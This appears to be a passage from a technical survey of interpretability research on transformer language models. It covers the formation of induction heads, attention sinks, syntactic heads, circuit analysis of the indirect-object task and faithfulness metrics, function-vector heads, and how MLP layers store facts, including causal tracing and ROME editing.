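If the transition happens at a regular time, it should be possible to predict it before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 350 million parameters on web text and also examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, up to 7 billion parameters. They varied the batch size $B$, the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is approximately

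$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. Dividing $N$ by $B \times C$, the number of tokens per update, gives the number of updates:

| Batch size | Context size | Tokens per update | Tokens at emergence | Updates at emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 820 million | 390 |

When the batch size doubles, the heads specialise after about 23 per cent fewer updates but about 55 per cent more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986, and repeating six of the configurations with two more random seeds gave similar timings. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

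The formula is less accurate for the models of Olsson and colleagues, which were trained on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. It predicts the change at about 370 million tokens, but even the small models did not go through it until after a billion. Their contexts were longer than any in the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the constant may depend on conditions that the formula leaves out.

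Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and varied the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens at which a word A recurs after an earlier "A B", and reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10 per cent and reliability was 30 per cent, but not when the two figures were swapped. In both cases, 3 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair, but a head that copies would be right 30 per cent of the time in the first text and only 10 per cent in the second. Across 60 models trained on such text, the strength of the heads was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

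No head developed the usual attention pattern of an induction head when each token was generated independently of the one before, even with frequent, reliable repetitions added, though other measures showed some copying. In natural text, no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated pairs. Chan and colleagues had found with labelled drawings that clustered repetition in the training data favours use of the context, and these results extend that finding to next-token prediction.

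Earlier formation doesn't always give a better model. Raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the loss rose again, probably because the models received fewer updates on the same amount of text.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in a trained model attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing when it has nothing to contribute. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token has to attend somewhere even when there isn't one. If all of 100 positions score zero, the head adds an average over the whole text to the residual stream. If the first position scores 7 and the rest score zero, the first gets 92 per cent of the attention,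 and the head adds almost nothing provided its value vector there is small.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a preprint by a single author, compares when sinks and induction heads form. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. A head counted as an induction head if it paid the right earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as it would by spreading attention evenly. For sinks the threshold was 30 times. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached a milestone:

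| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10 per cent of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50 per cent of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| Share of sinks at the end of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Xu concludes that induction circuits and sinks form in separate transitions in the two OLMo models, at training token counts that differ by a factor of 10 to 20. That factor depends on using a 50 per cent threshold for sinks. At 10 per cent, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two, and in Pythia both milestones fall at the same checkpoint. The figure of 20 billion tokens for OLMoE is its earliest published checkpoint, so its induction heads may have formed much sooner. The order is still clear in OLMo, which had no sinks at 23 billion tokens.

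Sinks spread gradually in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo their share rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. With one training run per model, it is hard to say whether architecture, data or chance explains the difference. In all three models, the earliest sinks appeared in the middle layers, and the first two layers had none at any checkpoint. Xu suggests that sinks are not useful to a head until earlier layers have mixed information between positions.

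The Pythia data also provide a rough check of the formula for induction heads. Pythia models were trained on about 2 million tokens per update, for which the formula gives 820 million tokens (second row of the earlier table). In the head that later became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, attention to the right token was 0.2 times the even level at 0.54 billion tokens, 3.9 times at 1.07 billion and 172 times at 6.3 billion. The rise therefore began at about the predicted time.

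### Heads that change roles

A model can keep an ability while the heads responsible for it change. For each model, Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The final sets have only three or four heads, so a single head changes the figure a lot. OLMo's overlap was low because it gained induction heads later, not because it lost any of its early ones, while Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their strongest. By contrast, no head that became a sink ever stopped being one.

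Xu tested whether the heads that lost their induction pattern still mattered by removing them and running the model on random text with one repeated pair. In Pythia, removing three such heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed but did not lower it at the end of training, by which time all three had become sinks. One head in OLMoE had also lost its induction pattern completely, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which may help other heads find the token that came next. The final models got only 4 to 5 per cent of these predictions right before any heads were removed, so Xu compared each drop in accuracy with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

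One head in OLMoE attended to earlier copies of the current token throughout training and never showed the induction pattern, yet it mattered about as much as heads that did. Searching only for heads with the induction pattern can therefore miss parts of the circuit. An explanation that names the right heads at one checkpoint may also name the wrong ones later.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports a similar separation between algorithm and components for a harder task, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The individual heads involved changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components for it, and their circuits tended to be more stable, though some circuits changed considerably even late in training. These results give more reason to expect that an algorithm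 found in a small, fully trained model will also occur in a larger one, though probably in different heads.

### Syntactic heads and a test during training

Attention heads also specialise abruptly in tasks other than copying. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. In trained BERT models, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. To predict "nests" as the object of "builds", for example, one head might attend to the verb and another to the adjective "ugly".

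Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random starting points. At each checkpoint, they measured how accurately the attention weights recovered the grammatical links that linguists had annotated in newspaper sentences. They also tested whether the model scored the grammatical sentence higher in pairs that differ in a single point of grammar. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, attention to grammatically linked words rose abruptly and then levelled off. Accuracy on the sentence pairs began to climb sharply only after that.

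This order suggests that the model needs the heads to learn grammar, but both changes could have had a common cause. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the linked words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the syntactic heads and a negative one encourages them. With the heads suppressed throughout training, the model never showed the sharp improvement on the sentence pairs. This is better evidence than the order of events that the heads cause the improvement. However, grammatically linked words also carry a lot of information about each other's meaning, and the penalty makes that information harder for the model to use.

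Encouraging syntactic heads throughout training improved the model early on but made it worse later. Suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that relying on syntactic attention early crowds out some other useful strategy. Some evidence for this is that when the heads were suppressed throughout training, the loss had its own sudden drop at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the suppression only after that drop damaged the model and blocked the syntactic heads in the long term.

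Chen and colleagues also estimated the complexity of the model's internal vectors as the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. This complexity fell for most of training but rose between the appearance of syntactic heads and the improvement in grammar. One would not expect that rise if learning were just increasingly tight compression, as comparisons like Ted Chiang's might suggest. They call the rise a memorisation phase, though greater complexity does not by itself show that a model is storing individual examples.

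### Stages in the geometry of the loss

The methods so far require a researcher to decide which kind of head to look for. An alternative is to measure how the loss changes when one slightly alters the weights. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty above) describes how quickly the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss, $\epsilon$, gets smaller:

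$$\text{volume}(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. If the loss is $w^2$, the weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the intervals have lengths of 0.02 and 0.2, so the second model needs to specify its weight much less precisely. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simpler solution in this sense.

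Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated this coefficient during transformer training and found that its trajectory changed at points that coincided with recognisable stages of development. They matched these changes to known events only after training, so the results do not yet show that the coefficient can reveal a previously unidentified stage.

According to the same survey, George Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to single heads of a two-layer attention-only transformer. Heads of the same type had similar curves. Heads with high values tended to memorise more multigrams (common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them), while those with low values tended to follow simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets. The measure thus helped to separate the types without a test designed for each. Estimating it takes a lot of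 computation, and so far researchers have done this for individual heads only in toy models.

### The same model with another random seed

Training usually starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data may produce different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They repeated most configurations 50 times with different seeds, but repeated the largest, which had 12 layers, only five times. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer of every other run for the head with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts. A similarity of 1 means the attention weights are identical.

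In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of heads across runs was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in middle layers were generally the least reproducible, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the rest of the update, made heads noticeably more similar across runs of the deeper models and hardly changed the models' prediction quality. The similarity measure compares only where heads attend and does not cover their outputs.

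The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads that write to it, so different sets of heads may produce much the same overall representation. But Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with a measure that ignores rotations of the vector space and compared attention weights directly, so the two scores are not on the same scale.

In an experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), six runs of a 51-million-parameter model all learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, but each used different heads. In one run, removing four heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. A list of head numbers from one run would therefore not help locate the circuit in another.

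### Cause and prediction

Checkpoints show the order in which heads and abilities form during training. A head that forms after an ability first appears can't have caused that first appearance, while one that forms earlier may be a cause, a side effect or a coincidence. Removing the head from a checkpoint shows whether the ability depends on it at that stage of training. To show that the model needed the head to learn the ability, researchers have to change the training itself, as with smeared keys and the penalty on syntactic attention.

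Barez and colleagues describe a more general design, the forked run. Researchers continue training from one checkpoint two or more times, vary a single factor and compare the results. This can show when the factor matters. For instance, damaging the training data early on can leave a permanent deficit, while the same damage later does not. Continuing training several times takes a lot of computing power for a large model.

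Some internal changes come before the behaviour they support. Besides the syntactic heads, the survey cites attention circuits for recalling facts, which form during a plateau before performance improves. Such changes might give early warning of new abilities, but nearly all the evidence is retrospective. As with the progress measures for modular addition, researchers have to study the finished model first to know what to look for at earlier checkpoints.

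In Xu's work on the three larger models, the variety of outputs from Pythia's strongest induction head rose sharply at 0.54 billion tokens, well before the head crossed the threshold for induction at 6.3 billion. This measure was also high by the time of the crossing in all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled. But Xu chose these heads because they had become induction heads. Many heads with other roles also have varied outputs, and Xu acknowledges that ranking heads by this measure doesn't pick out the induction circuit. To use it to predict which heads will become induction heads, one would have to set a threshold in advance and count the false positives.

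The formula from Aoyama and colleagues is closer to a real forecast because researchers can calculate it before training begins. However, it predicts when a circuit they already understand will form, and they cannot use it to find unknown ones. Barez and colleagues also cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. From this, Snell and colleagues could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Their method predicts only whether a model can do the task, and does not distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that has stored the answers.

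## Interventions on trained models: circuits of attention heads

The best-known circuit found by intervening on a trained model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit through GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

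A model can solve the task simply by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the repeated name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. This measure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model completes about 80 per cent of such sentences correctly.

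### Computing a patching score

Patching, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome, can also measure how much a single head contributes to the choice of "Mary". The numbers here are invented. On the original prompt, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3. On an altered prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer is "John" and the difference is −3. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, replaces the head's output with its output from the original run, and gets a difference of 1.5. The share of the effect restored is

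$$\frac{1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%$$

Changing a head's output everywhere also changes everything downstream, so the measured effect doesn't distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" directly from one that only influences a later head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes a head's output only on its way to a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of one later head. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. They began with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

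### From the repeated name to the answer

They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | Mark "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
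| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Final "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The three name movers copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through one of these heads' output weights, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The choice between "Mary" and "John" therefore depends on which name the name movers attend to. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

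The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8 per cent of that same drop. These heads mostly send a pointer to a place in the sentence, which works for any name. This result would be hard to explain if the model had stored answers for particular pairs of names.

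The two negative name movers push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong. Unexpectedly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with the largest effect. Only four of these closely resembled name movers before the removal. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

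The explanation covers only the attention heads, with all the MLP layers left in place. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but it failed when all of these later layers were removed together. The study does not explain what they contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values from the sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the model's performance it reproduced, was 87 per cent.

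A high score does not mean that the circuit includes everything the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, within 0.1. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, either of which is enough. Each would pass the faithfulness test by itself, but an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the gap

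$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to $K$, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

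The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove so that removing this head as well would change the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value. Every head in the circuit therefore contributes, but the circuit doesn't capture everything the model can do when parts of the model are disabled.

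Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model picks out the right name because the other is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk, so both names occurred twice. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They admit that one could have thought of these examples without the circuit. Still, the result suggests that the model follows a general rule about repetition, which works for any names but only partly captures who is receiving the milk.

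### When the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the faithfulness test with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads, although they describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the score rose substantially, and when they also used the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores were generally lower when they replaced outputs with values from a single altered sentence rather than an average over many, or when they ablated at every token position. The score also varied with the order of the names in the sentence.

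The percentage also depends on how it is calculated. In the patching example, a logit difference of 1.5 counted as 75 per cent because the scale started at −3. Wang's faithfulness measure divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 1.5/3, or 50 per cent. The method of averaging also affects the result. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 90 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 150, gives 112.5. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the real data. On individual prompts, the circuit often did much better or much worse than the model, so the 87 per cent average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

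They argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Averages over sentences with the same structure still contain the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested with them only has to choose between names. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also supply it. They checked this argument on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, in which three automatic search methods had previously failed to find the "correct" circuits. The benchmark defined those circuits by the connections needed when ablation sets values to zero, while the search methods substituted values from other inputs. Once the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

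So a figure like 87 per cent means little unless we know which ablation produced it. The evidence for the main heads' roles is stronger, because it also includes attention patterns, output weights and the errors on doubled names. An analysis without ablation also gives some support. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured how far the directions in which one head writes overlap with those from which a later head reads. The overlap is $\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions. In GPT-2 small, it was high between an S-inhibition head and several name mover and backup heads, and between previous token heads and induction heads, as Wang's circuit would suggest. Many other heads also overlap strongly, so the measure could not have identified the circuit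 without Wang's labels.

Ablations can fail for more basic reasons, such as faulty code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a naive implementation that changes the logits without removing the chosen head's output. The paper checks its own code for this fault, selects candidate heads on one part of the data, and compares the top five with 1,000 random groups of five. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from losing those particular heads or from losing any five.

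### Reuse across tasks and models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, then studied prompts that list several coloured objects and ask for the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 per cent of their heads. At least for this pair of tasks, the model does not have wholly separate circuits, as it might if its circuits together resembled a very large lookup table.

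The model got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the one for names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The same copying heads produced the right colour once other heads steered them properly, which is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone. The result also means that the model had a suitable procedure but often failed to apply it.

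Other models divide the work among their heads differently from GPT-2. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Pythia models on the indirect-object task and found small contributions scattered over many layers, with no dominant group. A description of GPT-2's circuit may therefore describe another model's method well but be a poor guide to which heads carry it out.

Some types of head recur widely. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that move one step along a familiar sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from one number to the next. They found these heads in several model families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads rely partly on features that represent a number's last digit, and editing these features changed the heads' output. Successor heads combine lookup and rules. The model has to store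 the order of the days, because nothing about the word "Monday" implies "Tuesday", but one head can apply the operation "next" to several sequences.

### Heads that carry a task

A name mover head copies a word from the prompt, but the answer to the few-shot prompt "Peru: Lima. Kenya: Nairobi. France:" doesn't appear in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found heads that carry information about the task, in this case something like "give the capital".

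To find them, one first averages each head's output over many prompts for the same task. One then shuffles the answers in the examples ("Peru: Nairobi. Kenya: Lima. France:"), so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Finally, one replaces a single head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the intact prompts. If $\bar a$ is that average, the head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

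$$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a = \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

Summing the averages from the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector. Inserting this vector into a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task. The vector resembles the task vector that Gibson and colleagues found in small models trained on Markov chains. The function vector for capitals can specify which relation to apply, but the model still has to retrieve "Paris" from what it has stored about France.

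Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They tested each model on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt. The top 2 per cent of heads of each type did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the top function-vector heads typically ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

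Removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt first removed each type of head without sparing the other. Removing either type lowered few-shot accuracy, but removing function-vector heads lowered it more. They then removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

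This seems to contradict the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, even in large models. But they measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, not success on few-shot tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, the result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. In those models, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models got larger. So the claim holds up fairly well for loss and poorly for few-shot accuracy in large models of this kind.

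The scoring method favours function-vector heads in this comparison. Their score is based on how much they help with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score is based on attention to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using one set of tasks to choose the heads and another to test them, but the function-vector score is still closer to what the test measures.

The order of events in training also complicates the conclusion. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000, so they can't explain the first improvement. Many of them had started as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model develop the function-vector mechanism. Testing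 this would require suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

The balance also depends on how developers build the model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard 36-layer model with two alternatives of the same effective depth. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and the other ran a block of layers twice in each pass. Removing the top induction heads harmed both few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in these two models than in the standard one. Function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, most strong induction heads came from heads that had formed early and been duplicated with their layers. A finding about which heads drive few-shot learning may therefore not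 hold for a model with a different training history.

Evidence from speech is harder to interpret. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads that best match repeated speech or text substantially reduced in-context learning in SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, while removing random heads had little effect. The study chose these heads only by how well they matched repetition, as in Yin and Steinhardt's first round, so some may also encode information about the task.

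### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy text token by token from induction heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. The second kind attend to the ends of multi-token words and output a representation of the word that does not depend on the language.

Feucht and colleagues separated the two routes by ablation. They found that token-copying heads were essential for reproducing nonsense strings, while meaning-copying heads were essential for translating words. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. These results help explain the translating heads that Olsson and colleagues found in their largest model. They also matter for interpreting verbatim output, since a model that repeats a passage from its prompt may have processed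 its meaning at the same time.

### How much depends on the top induction head

Even plain copying doesn't depend on one or two heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models improve at predicting a block of random tokens when it appears a second time, then removed each model's five strongest induction heads. This eliminated up to 63.7 per cent of the improvement, but only 4.7 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large, the two least affected models, apparently because other heads compensated.

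Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and compared the damage to copying with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The difference was statistically significant in three models and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer from the same block did about as much damage as removing the head, or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the MLP layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41.

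An MLP layer is much larger than a single head, so one would expect removing it to do more general damage. The experiment also tests only one MLP layer per model, on an artificial copying task. It is still a reason not to attribute the whole computation to attention heads just because their patterns are easier to read, but it doesn't establish that MLP layers do the copying.

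## Interventions on trained models: how facts are stored and recalled

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to retrieve the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers have studied this process most closely in two older models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters).

### MLP layers as key-value memories

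Apart from a constant, one can write the output of an MLP layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron's key $k_i$ is a row of the first weight matrix and determines which inputs activate the neuron. Its value $v_i$ is a column of the second matrix, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The layer therefore has the form of a memory that matches an input against many keys and returns a weighted sum of their values.

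*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what such a memory contains by studying 160 randomly chosen neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, a neuron's openings mostly shared wording, such as ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

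The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to each value to find the token it promoted most, then checked whether that token followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. Most neurons showed no match, but in the upper layers up to 3.5 per cent did. Random guessing would match 0.0004 per cent of the time, so keys and values are clearly connected.

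The memory also combines many entries to produce an answer, rather than looking up a single one as in a table. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting a model's internal vectors into features.

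### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for finding where a model recalls a particular fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

The first run is normal, and the researcher saves every internal vector. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which obscures which building is meant and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run uses the same noise but restores one saved vector, at a single layer and position, to measure how much of the lost probability this recovers.

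Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also matter in the last layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The important site in the middle layers, several words before the answer, was a new discovery. Restoring MLP outputs at that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

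From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject as soon as the model has read its name, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to overwrite single facts in one MLP layer, using a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ as an associative memory. The key $k_*$ is now the whole pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, not the weights of one neuron, and $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is

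$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other subjects receive the same correction, scaled down according to how little their keys resemble $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a subject whose key had a cosine of 0.1 with $k_*$ would receive a tenth of it.

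Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the original answer remained more probable than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this figure to 40.4 per cent. The edited model also wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician", so the edit had changed more than how the model completed one sentence.

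### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing finds vectors that carry information about the answer, but doesn't show how the model selects the one attribute the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

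Researchers prevented the final position from attending to certain earlier words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

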